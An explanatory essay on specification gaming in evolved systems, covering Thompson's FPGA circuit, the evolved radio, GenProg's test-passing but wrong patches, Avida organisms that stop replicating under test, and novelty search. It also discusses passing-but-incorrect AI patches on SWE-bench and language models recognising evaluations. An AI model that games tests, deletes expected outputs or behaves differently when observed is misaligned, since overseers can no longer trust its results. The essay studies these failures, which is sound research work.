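Thompson ran 50 circuits per generation for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts whatever the input. At generation 220, the best one basically copied the input to the output. Later circuits produced waveforms that Thompson wrote would look absurd to a digital designer. By about generation 4,100, the output had no visible errors.

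To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

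The circuit worked perfectly across the temperature range of about 10°C to which the population had been exposed during evolution. Outside that range, the output occasionally jumped to the wrong voltage. This happened at 43°C, with a light bulb next to the chip, and at 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening. The circuit's timing depended entirely on the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

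The evolved circuit also depended on its position on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population into another region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. A different member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson suspected that another chip would cause similar trouble and planned to test several, but had not yet done so.

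Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a circuit on a modern chip to produce a set number of pulses per second. The pulses were irregular even on that chip. When the researchers copied the circuit to three other chips of the same model, two produced no output and the third pulsed at a very different frequency. Even a simple oscillator designed by hand ran at between 9.4 and 9.9 megahertz on four supposedly identical chips. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a tone discriminator evolved on the same family of modern chips, so Thompson's result did not depend on one discontinued product.

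### An oscillator that received radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. Layzell connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches and aimed for 25 kilohertz without capacitors, the usual timing components. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, which created a bootstrap problem. Layzell solved it by also rewarding strong output, even if it was only noise.

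The fitness function gave no credit for frequencies of 60 hertz or below, so that a circuit could not score by picking up the 50-hertz hum of the British mains. In 10 of 20 runs, evolution produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, which were steady enough over the 2-millisecond measurement to look like a good oscillation. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

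A few of the circuits that did oscillate stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, although they worked again once the computer reloaded them. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while connected to an oscilloscope, because it gave them a path to ground.

Bird and Layzell regard the radio as an achievement as well as a failure, because evolution had built a sensor that nobody had specified. They argue that a simulation could hardly do the same, since its programmer must decide in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit. A programmer simulating ten transistors would not think to include the PC across the room.

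### Exploit or fragile solution?

The radio was an exploit because Layzell wanted a circuit that generated a signal. This one amplified a signal from the PCs, so it would have had nothing to amplify if they were switched off.

Thompson's circuit is harder to classify as exploitation of a fitness function. Unlike Sims's toppling creatures, which never walked under any conditions, it did its job of telling the tones apart under the conditions in which it evolved. Its output was also sensible for frequencies it had never encountered, with a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kilohertz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kilohertz. Using the physics of the silicon was the purpose of the experiment, so the use of cells with no visible connection to the output was allowed.

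Whether Thompson's circuit works well enough depends on the goal. A manufacturer needs a design that works on every chip of a given model, in summer and winter. Performance on one corner of one chip at about 31°C is only a proxy for that, so a circuit that relies on the peculiarities of that corner gets too high a score. Thompson had the more modest goal of taking a first step towards pattern recognition, and thought it unreasonable to expect the circuit to work at temperatures the population had not experienced. Judged by that goal, the circuit was a valid solution that lacked robustness.

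The two diagnoses call for different repairs. Layzell's fitness function rewarded amplified noise, so either the score had to change or the circuit had to be shielded from the PCs. Thompson could keep the same score and vary the conditions. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to reward circuits that worked on all of them. He later built such a test environment and called it the Evolvatron. Like Jakobi's noise, it lowers the score of candidates that depend on something that changes from trial to trial.

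A circuit that has to work on ten chips, however, can't use the peculiarities of any one of them, and those peculiarities may be part of the reason 32 cells were enough. Whitley and colleagues call it wasteful to ignore such peculiarities, but acknowledge that most researchers evolve circuits in simulation, because manufacturers need designs that work on every device.

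## A program-repair system rewarded for passing tests

Software tests, which run a program on known inputs and check the results, are much like fitness functions. In 2009 Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest introduced GenProg, which uses a program's tests to evolve repairs for its bugs. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012) that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real software for $8 each. Other researchers then checked those repairs one by one, so for GenProg, unlike for Sims's toppling creatures or Layzell's radio, there is a count of how often a perfect score came with the intended result.

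### How GenProg breeds a patch

The user supplies a faulty program written in C and a set of tests. Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair*, divide the tests into negative ones, which trigger the bug, and positive ones, which encode what the program must keep doing. If a variant passes *P* positive tests and *N* negative tests, its fitness is a weighted sum:

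$$f = w_P P + w_N N$$

The weights *w* set how much each kind of test counts. The search succeeds when a variant passes every test.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe how GenProg makes its variants. It records which parts of the program run during each test and concentrates its changes on the parts that run during the failing ones. It can delete code there or copy in code from elsewhere in the same program, but it never writes a new line. The method therefore depends on the program already containing the code needed for the repair. GenProg's four creators discuss this assumption, known as the plastic surgery hypothesis, in a retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). They add that about 30% of random mutations to source code are harmless, which is more than one might expect.

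In the 2012 experiments, the genotype was a list of edits and the phenotype was the behaviour of the edited program. Crossover mixed the lists of two parents. According to a bibliography of genetic programming compiled by Langdon, each run had 40 variants per generation and lasted at most ten generations, with ten runs in parallel for each bug. The programs totalled about 5.1 million lines of code.

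### Passing without repairing

One of GenProg's first subjects was a small web server, nullhttpd. An attacker could take control of it through POST, the type of request a browser uses to submit a form. In the talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) recounted that the server came with five tests, such as fetching the index page, and that GenProg repaired the bug by removing POST altogether. Adding a sixth test produced a good repair. The table shows why, assuming that every test counts equally, that one further test reproduces the attack, and that the added test makes an ordinary POST request.

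| Version of the server | Score on the original tests | Score with the added test |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 5 of 6 | 6 of 7 |
| POST removed | 6 of 6 | 6 of 7 |
| Attack blocked, POST still works | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |

The server without POST scores the same as the properly repaired one on the original tests, and a single deletion is much easier to find than a proper repair. When the tests are extended, the server without POST scores no better than the one with the bug.

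GenProg similarly exploited the tests for a sorting program when MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated it. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. A program that turned 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1 would also have passed. Sorting also requires the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input, but nobody had written a test for that.

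In another experiment, the fitness function compared each variant's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. Lehman and colleagues recount that after several generations, many plainly broken variants suddenly had perfect scores. One variant had deleted the files, and from then on the test code gave perfect scores to that variant and all of its peers, regardless of their code. Floreano and Mondada's random driving between trials kept one candidate from affecting the next. The equivalent precaution here is to restore the files before each test, or to store them where the variants can't write.

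GenProg also produced programs that slept forever. The researchers had limited processor time to catch variants stuck in endless loops, but a sleeping program uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have been a better proxy for whether a program finished. Other variants in Weimer's list shut down the command shell that had started them, or used up so much memory that the operating system began killing GenProg itself. Some sent the developers so many emails that Amazon, whose computers the developers were using, warned them about spam.

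Weimer suggested checking whether an empty program, an endless loop, or a program that always crashes could pass each test. Tests written for human programmers often fail this check, because no programmer would hand in an empty program as a repair.

### The audit of 2015

A patch that passes all the tests is called plausible. A correct patch makes the program do what its developers intend. If *T* is the set of tested inputs, *D* the set of all inputs the program might receive, *p*(*x*) the patched program's output and *s*(*x*) the intended output, then

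$$\text{plausible: } p(x)=s(x) \text{ for all } x \in T \qquad \text{correct: } p(x)=s(x) \text{ for all } x \in D$$

A computer can check whether a patch is plausible, but a person usually has to check whether it is correct, because *s* is rarely written down in full. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers before 2015 seldom measured correctness and mostly counted patches that passed the tests.

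Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard of MIT downloaded the patches that GenProg's authors had published, ran them on the original tests, and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Long later explained in a talk that the group had set out to introduce a repair algorithm of its own, and that reviewers' comments turned the paper into a study of correctness. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found:

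| | Patches | Bugs with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Passed the tests when run properly | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

The auditors also concluded that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes of functionality, so there had been nothing to repair.

Most of the reported repairs therefore failed the tests that were supposed to have selected them. This happened because passing the tests, itself a proxy for correctness, was judged by a still weaker proxy. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal of success, and not whether the image was correct. As a result, 137 of the 155 libtiff patches that GenProg accepted produced wrong output. The auditors understood that libtiff's developers had written these scripts.

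The test script for PHP, a programming language, was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of the language. When a process ends, Unix reports a number with two parts, one for the exit code and one that records a crash. GenProg's test harness discarded the second part. A patch that broke PHP badly enough could therefore crash the test script, and the harness would record a pass. Weimer had described this problem in his 2013 talk as a repair that amounted to "always segfault", meaning always crash.

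Of the 110 patches that passed the tests, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion or to inserting one statement that made the program skip some of its code. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, so a patch could pass every test by removing that feature. One such patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress any file that wasn't empty. Another removed a faulty safety check from libtiff and reopened an old security hole that let an attacker run code remotely.

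The auditors then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality and tries deletions in a fixed order rather than evolving patches. On the same 105 bugs, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. Systematic deletion therefore did at least as well on this benchmark as GenProg's mutation and recombination.

Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches when Qi and colleagues reran it. They repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and ran GenProg again on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches, which passed the new tests but were also wrong. After two more tests were added, it produced none. Lehman and colleagues write that closing the loopholes in their examples eventually led to properly repaired programs, and the sixth test for nullhttpd also worked. But a better fitness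 function helps only if the search can reach a good candidate. A rival system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, while GenProg's contained correct patches for only 3 of those 20.

The score also gave the search little guidance. Most of these programs failed just one test, so a variant either passed it or scored no better than the original program. This is the bootstrap problem again. A version of GenProg that searched at random reportedly found patches faster than the standard version.

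### The reply from GenProg's authors

The GenProg researchers accepted much of the criticism. On the website for their later collection of bugs, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, they say that they had relied on tests from each project's original developers. They concede that some of these tests are inadequate for strong claims about correctness, single out libtiff's as particularly weak, and thank Qi and colleagues for their work. In 2017 four of the GenProg researchers published a note that addressed some of the audit's points and gave results with other test scripts. Their laboratory, squaresLab, now marks the original 105 bugs as deprecated on its page *Experiments and data sets used for GenProg publications* and directs researchers to a corrected set.

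In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues still defend the use of tests and some of the deletions. They point out that tests are always a partial specification, but that almost every later repair system relies on them too, because few real programs come with anything better. They also argue that comparing a patch with the developer's own fix is probably too strict, since there are many ways to fix a bug. One GenProg patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server, removed a faulty loop, which limited a certain tag to values up to 127. The software defines only 30 tags, so nobody would notice the limit.

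Another patch closed a security hole in PHP but also stopped PHP from replacing single characters in text. The researchers replayed 12,000 past requests to a web server, and the share whose output changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. If the goal is to keep a server safe overnight until a programmer wakes up, the patch serves that goal and is not an exploit of the fitness function.

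The argument is sound, but it covers few of the patches in the audit. It doesn't apply to the 304 that failed the original tests. For the others they judged incorrect, Qi and colleagues supplied a test that each patch failed, rather than relying on a difference from the developer's fix. A patch that leaves gzip unable to decompress files, for example, is useless even as an overnight fix.

### Tests kept out of the search

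An easier way to detect bad patches is to divide the tests into two sets. The search uses one set, and researchers run the other only on the finished patch. A patch that passes the first set but fails some of the second has overfitted, meaning it fits the tests used to select it but not the intended task.

Smith and colleagues, including Le Goues, tested GenProg on 778 faulty versions of six short programs that students had written for a first programming course. GenProg searched for patches using the instructor's tests. The researchers then ran the patches on a second set of tests, which they had generated largely by software from a model solution. By definition, every patch passed all the tests used in its search. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. Patches did better when the search used more of the instructor's tests. They did much worse when the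 researchers swapped the two sets, so the source of the tests mattered as well as their number.

The students overfitted too, and GenProg did no worse than they did. While working on the assignment, they could submit their programs as often as they liked, but saw only how many of the instructor's tests had passed. A fitness function gives an evolutionary search nearly the same information. But the model solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the percentages may not apply to large programs.

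Held-out tests are useful only as long as they stay out of the search. If researchers use them to choose between patches or add them to the fitness function, they are selecting for patches that pass those tests. The search that produced the 13 new patches in the audit already used the tests that had exposed the earlier failures.

### How often passing patches are wrong today

Language models now write most experimental patches, and researchers still use tests to judge them. A common benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. It runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed each problem. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches by three leading tools that had passed the benchmark's tests. When they ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They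 then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the human fix, and found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Because a patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct, they inspected a sample of these by hand. They estimated that about 11% of all the passing patches were incorrect.

For GenProg, the equivalent figure was 105 out of 110, or 95%. The comparison is rough because the programs and tests differ, but the improvement is very large. Some of the remaining errors resemble the earlier ones. In a mathematics library, a check for imaginary coordinates wrongly rejected real ones when a certain setting was off. The developers corrected the check, but one tool's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off, so the library then accepted imaginary coordinates as well.

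Software maintainers judge patches on more than correctness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 patches by AI models without knowing who or what had written them (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human work. Not all of the rejected patches were faulty, as some were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

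The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, and later models may do better. In February 2026, OpenAI advised against further use of the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that the problems or their solutions may have appeared in models' training data. A model trained on the developers' fix is more likely to produce a correct patch, so the error rate on unfamiliar bugs could be higher than 11%.

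## Digital organisms that behaved differently under test

GenProg copied the program variants that passed its tests. In artificial life, the programs copy themselves, so a researcher who wants to steer them has to change their environment or remove some of them. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, did both. He tested the programs and removed any that had begun to replicate faster. The population still evolved to replicate faster, because its members stopped replicating during the test.

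### Programs that live off other programs

In *Avida*, Ofria and Wilke describe a failed early attempt to evolve self-copying programs. Steen Rasmussen built a system in 1990 in which programs shared a computer's memory and sometimes made errors when copying their instructions. The programs soon wrote so much code into each other that none could copy itself any more.

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built a system called Tierra that kept programs from overwriting one another by letting each write only in its own block of memory. Programs could still read and run their neighbours' code. The memory held 60,000 instructions, and the programs took turns using the processor. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Mutations came from random changes to stored and copied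 instructions.

Tierra had no fitness function. Ray argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that selection by preset criteria could never be as creative as natural selection, because organisms left to themselves would find ways of exploiting each other that no designer would think of. He wrote a single ancestor, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. He expected to adjust the system for perhaps years before anything interesting happened, but Lehman and colleagues report that complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

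Parasites were among the first new organisms to evolve. The ancestor measured its own length by searching for a short pattern of instructions that marked its end. A similar pattern, different in one place, marked the start of its copying code. One mutation could turn the second pattern into the first, and the program then measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those. Its offspring had no copying code. But when an offspring searched for the pattern marking that code and didn't find it in its own block, the search continued into nearby memory. If the search reached a complete program, the offspring used that program's copying code to copy itself.

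The parasite had 44% less to copy than its host, and it harmed the host only by competing with it for space. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which took well under an hour on Ray's laptop. Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that could overcome it. "Hyper-parasites" appeared later. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code did not hand control back, and from then on the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite.

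Nobody had asked for the parasites, but they were not exploits in the sense used so far, because Ray wanted an increasing variety of organisms and they added to it. If he had wanted programs that could reproduce unaided, the 45-instruction parasites would have counted as exploits.

Even without a score, Ray influenced what evolved in Tierra through the way he allocated processor time. Giving every program the same amount per turn favoured short programs, while giving each an amount proportional to its length favoured neither short nor long ones.

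### Avida's rewards for arithmetic

In 1992 the physicist Chris Adami began using Tierra to evolve programs that solved mathematical problems. He gave them extra processor time when they output, for example, the sum of two numbers they had read. The next year Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined him to build a new system, Avida, which gave researchers more control and better measurements.

An Avida population lives in a fixed number of cells, with one organism in each. A newborn usually takes a cell from another organism, which dies, so fast replicators fill the available space. Each organism can read numbers from its environment, calculate with them, and output the result. If the result matches one of the logical operations on the researcher's list, the organism and its offspring have a higher speed rating after the next division. An organism with twice the rating runs twice as many instructions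 in the same time.

This arrangement combines explicit and implicit selection. A person decides which calculations make an organism run faster, but no procedure ranks the organisms and picks parents. The rewards still have a strong effect. Ofria and Wilke report an experiment in which 50 populations were rewarded for eight simpler operations and for a harder one, which compares two numbers bit by bit and needs at least 19 coordinated instructions. The harder operation evolved in 23 of them. It never evolved in another 50 populations that were rewarded only for that operation, which is another case of the bootstrap problem.

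### A filter against improvement

Ofria was studying very high mutation rates, at which a slow replicator can beat a fast one. Suppose the fast type has ten offspring and mutations ruin six, while the slow type has seven and mutations ruin two. The slow type leaves five working offspring and the fast type four. Caltech, where part of the Avida team worked, describes this effect as "survival of the flattest", because the winner occupies a low, broad peak in a landscape of possible genotypes, where any small mutation makes little difference.

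To study this robustness separately, Ofria had to stop organisms from gaining speed by learning new calculations. He set Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and run the mutant alone in a test environment. Avida deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent and otherwise returned it to the population. This should have kept replication rates from rising.

Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to climb. Ofria found that the test environment supplied the same input numbers every time, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they read those numbers. In the population, where the numbers varied, they replicated faster than their ancestors had.

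The filter looked only for improvement, so it let through every mutant that did badly. That seems harmless, since an organism that can't replicate will leave no descendants. But the filter had no way to tell a sterile organism from one that was sterile only during the test. These invented figures give replication rates relative to the parent's:

| Mutant | Rate in the test | Rate in the population | What happens to it |
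|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 0.8 | 0.8 | Passes, then dwindles |
| Unchanged in speed | 1.0 | 1.0 | Passes, holds its own |
| Faster everywhere | 1.5 | 1.5 | Deleted |
| Faster, but stops on the test numbers | 0 | 1.5 | Passes, then spreads |

The test favoured organisms that replicated slowly, while competition in the population favoured those that replicated quickly. Ofria had therefore unintentionally selected for organisms that replicated more slowly in the test than in the population.

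Discover (2005), which interviewed Ofria, gives a slightly different account, in which the organisms stopped processing numbers when they recognised the test. Either behaviour would have let them pass. An organism that does no calculations earns no extra speed, so it looks no faster than its parent. Both accounts come from Ofria's recollection of one project, which is enough to establish that this can happen, but not how often.

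### How a program can "play dead" without a plan

Ofria told Discover that the organisms had in effect said, "Let's play dead." That describes the result well, but an Avida organism is typically a list of 50 to 1,000 simple instructions, and it can behave this way without representing a researcher, a test or the future.

One possible route takes two mutations. The first makes an organism stop copying itself when it reads a particular number. Avida uses 32-bit numbers, which have about 4.3 billion possible values, so an organism in the population almost never reads that number and the mutation has almost no effect on it. Many generations later, a descendant acquires a calculation that earns extra speed. If the test happens to use the number that stops it from copying, the descendant passes. If the mutations come in the opposite order, the organism gains speed first and the filter deletes it.

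If 1,000 fast mutants each stop in response to a different number, and one of those is the test number, the filter deletes 999 mutants and keeps one. The survivor discovered nothing about the test, because it already had its stopping rule. The others were deleted because their rules responded to the wrong numbers. Someone who sees only the survivor's descendants may mistakenly attribute the difference between their behaviour under observation and afterwards to a motive.

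### Random inputs and lucky organisms

Ofria's first fix was to draw the test inputs at random from the same distribution that the organisms encountered in the population, so that they could no longer recognize the test by its inputs. Replication rates still rose, though more slowly, because organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the calculations that sped up replication.

A mutant that performs such a calculation in half of its life cycles has a 50% chance of not performing it in the test, and so of looking no faster than its parent. About half of these mutants survive. Back in the population, the survivors still perform the calculation in half of their cycles. If the reward doubles an organism's speed, those cycles take half as long, so the average cycle takes three quarters of the normal time. A survivor therefore makes four copies in the time an ordinary organism takes to make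 three.

An organism needed to pass the test by luck only once, because Avida ran the test when a mutation occurred and exact copies of a survivor entered the population untested. The organism also did not need its own source of randomness. The inputs were random, so a program that performed the calculation only when the first number was even would do so about half of the time.

More tests per mutant would have helped, but less than one might expect. If the organism performs the calculation in a fraction *p* of its cycles, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is

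$$(1-p)^n$$

and, with a reward that doubles speed, it makes 1/(1 − *p*/2) times as many copies as an ordinary organism:

| Share of cycles with the calculation | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing ten tests | Copies, relative to an ordinary organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 1.03 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 1.33 |
| 90% | 10% | almost zero | 1.82 |
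| 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |

Ten tests would catch nearly all the organisms that perform the calculation half of the time, but most of those that perform it one time in twenty would still pass. Chance eliminates many mutants with an advantage as small as 3%, but a type that survived could grow from one organism in 10,000 to a majority within several hundred generations. Avida could run 20,000 generations a day on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. Once that type was common, a further mutation could make it perform the calculation slightly more often.

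### Measuring the lineage

Ofria eventually fixed the problem by dropping the separate test. He instead tracked replication rates along each lineage as the organisms lived and reproduced, and deleted any organism that was about to replicate faster than its ancestors.

The earlier filter used an organism's replication speed in a test environment as a proxy for its speed in the population. The system now measures speed in the population itself, so an organism gains nothing by stopping on certain numbers. One that performs a calculation half of the time may look ordinary for a while, but the system deletes it when its speed rises. An organism can survive only by replicating no faster than its ancestors did, which was the goal.

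Few researchers could copy this solution outside a computer. Avida runs every organism's instructions and can record each organism's parent, so it can check every organism continuously. A microbiologist studying bacteria would have to take samples and measure them elsewhere, which would reintroduce a separate test.

The lineage check also acts later than the original filter. The filter was supposed to stop a fast mutant before it entered the population, but the lineage check can detect one only by observing it there. This delay is acceptable when the worst that a fast organism can do is take over some memory.

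### Food, poison and a different kind of failure

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune's networks had alternated between eating and refusing items instead of learning which ones were food. Randomising the inputs solved this problem, but it only slowed Ofria's organisms down.

The reason can be worked out from the corrected experiment, which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune published in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015). Each agent lived for three years, and each year had a five-day summer and a five-day winter. Every day the agent met that season's four items, two nutritious and two poisonous, in random order, so it made 120 decisions in its lifetime. An agent that tries each unfamiliar item once and never forgets the result makes four mistakes, one for each poison, and gets 116 decisions right. If food and poison had strictly alternated, an agent that alternated between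 eating and refusing could have got all 120 right and beaten the learner, but in random order it gets about 60.

Guessing no longer worked once the order was random, because the fitness function rewarded correct choices and a network could reliably make them only by remembering the items. Ofria's filter, by contrast, only required an organism to look slow once, which any organism can do by chance.

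The alternating networks followed the same rule everywhere, whereas Ofria's organisms behaved one way on the test numbers and another way on the rest, and the second behaviour was the one that spread. Testing on fresh inputs exposes a network that alternates and an organism that stops on one fixed number, but it only sometimes catches an organism that varies its behaviour at random.

Researchers also cannot rely on an evolved network's wiring to detect the problem. Ellefsen and colleagues became suspicious of the alternating agents because their networks had almost no connections. Yet in the corrected experiment they deliberately selected for fewer connections, and the sparser networks learned new foods faster and forgot fewer old ones.

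*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) studied whether 12 language models could distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, a model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it.

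## A maze robot rewarded for novelty instead of progress

Sims's toppling creatures scored higher than early walkers, so selection favoured the wrong behaviour. A fitness function can also fail when the right behaviour earns the highest score. Evolution works by small changes, and if the changes that lead to the right behaviour lower the score at first, selection discards the candidates that carry them. Researchers call a fitness function deceptive when it steers selection in the wrong direction like this. Deception differs from the bootstrap problem, in which the score gives selection no direction.

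### A maze with misleading walls

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied deception with a simulated robot that had a fixed time to reach the exit of a maze. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacles, and four more showed roughly which way the exit lay. An evolved neural network steered the robot. Its fitness was

$$f = b - d$$

where *d* is the straight-line distance to the exit at the end of the trial and *b* is a constant that keeps the score positive.

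The researchers drew two mazes, both with dead ends that led towards the exit. In the medium maze, a robot could outscore those in the dead ends by weaving part of the way along a harder route. In the hard maze, the population had to pass through much lower scores first. Suppose a dead end stops 20 units short of the exit, while the correct route first leads to a point 150 units away from it. If *b* is 300, a robot stuck in the dead end scores 280 and one at that point on the correct route scores 150. The second robot is closer to solving the maze, but selection discards it. The score has no loophole, since a robot at the exit would score 300, but it ranks the steps towards the exit incorrectly.

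### Rewarding new behaviour

Novelty search, the alternative that Lehman and Stanley tested, replaces the fitness function with a measure of how much a candidate's behaviour differs from behaviour seen before:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here *x* is the new behaviour, and the *μ* terms are the *k* behaviours most similar to it. They come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were unusually novel when they appeared. The researcher chooses how to describe a behaviour and how to measure the difference, "dist", between two of them. In the maze, a robot's behaviour was the place where it stopped, and "dist" was the squared distance between two stopping places.

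With *k* = 3, a robot that stops in a crowded dead end, 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest predecessors, has a novelty of (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. One that stops 10, 12 and 14 units from its nearest predecessors scores about 147, even if it is further from the exit. The outer walls limit where a robot can stop, so the population soon fills the places that are easy to reach, and robots must then get around the inner walls to reach new ones. The program checked whether each robot had reached the exit, but used the result only to decide when to end the run.

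Both methods used the same evolutionary algorithm, which starts with small networks and gradually adds units and connections. A third version assigned fitness at random. Each method had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations in a run.

| Robots selected by | Medium maze solved | Average evaluations needed, medium maze | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
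| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | not reported | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, selecting for distance was no better than selecting at random. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later compared methods on an even more deceptive maze, with 100 runs per method. It reports that selection by distance never solved the maze, while novelty search solved it in 48 runs.

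Lehman and Stanley also bred controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, those selected for distance walked an average of 2.88 metres in 15 seconds, and those selected for novelty averaged 4.04 metres. The best distance-selected controller walked 6.8 metres, and the best novelty-selected one walked 13.7. A distance score rewards a robot for falling as far forward as it can, much as Sims's first score did. Over 40% of the distance-selected runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. Novelty search also rewards falling, but only until the population has tried the available ways to fall. After that, a robot has to stay upright to do something new.

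### Do ambitious goals mislead a search?

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, drew a much broader conclusion: "Most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." They argue that the steps towards a remarkable result seldom resemble it. Flatworms are among the ancestors of humans, but someone selecting flatworms for their resemblance to humans would have found little resemblance to select for. Their later book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, extends the claim to "just about any problem that's interesting", as quoted in a *Book Review* on LessWrong.

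Much of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing which ones will have offspring. Stanley was breeding an alien face there when its eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and a few generations later it was a car. Lehman and colleagues recount that this gave Stanley the idea for novelty search. Most of the site's recognisable pictures had immediate ancestors that looked like something else. When researchers set finished pictures as targets for the site's algorithm, it could not effectively breed them again.

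This evidence favours undirected search in one respect, because nobody had asked for a car and visitors would have been just as pleased with some other object. Undirected search could produce many impressive results and still be a poor way to get a particular one.

Lehman and Stanley's own test on 360 randomly generated mazes supports the same conclusion. This time they evolved small programs instead of neural networks, and ran each method ten times per maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than selection by distance. But both methods did worse as the shortest route grew longer, and neither reliably solved many mazes whose shortest route exceeded 80 squares.

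The hard maze is also stronger evidence against scoring by straight-line distance than against objectives in general. If the score had rewarded a shorter remaining distance along the corridors, every step on the correct route would have raised it. Calculating that distance requires a map, which the researchers had. Their argument is therefore strongest for problems where nobody knows the route to a solution, such as designing a machine that nobody yet knows how to build. They do not call novelty search "better" than selection for an objective, and they suggest using an ordinary fitness function to refine what it finds.

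### Choosing which differences count

Critics object that novelty is just another objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective describes where the search should go, while novelty search has no particular destination, and what counts as novel changes as the archive grows. But they also call novelty a proxy for the steps that lead to a solution, and it can fail as other proxies do. When they removed two outer walls from the hard maze, novelty search solved it in 5 of 100 runs and selection by distance in 2. A robot that had learned nothing about mazes could now stop somewhere new on the open ground outside just by heading in a slightly different direction.

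Novelty search may also weaken when behaviours can differ in very many ways. *BR-NS* (2021) explains that as a description of behaviour includes more numbers, the nearest and furthest neighbours often become almost equally distant. All candidates then look about equally novel, so selection has little basis for choosing between them.

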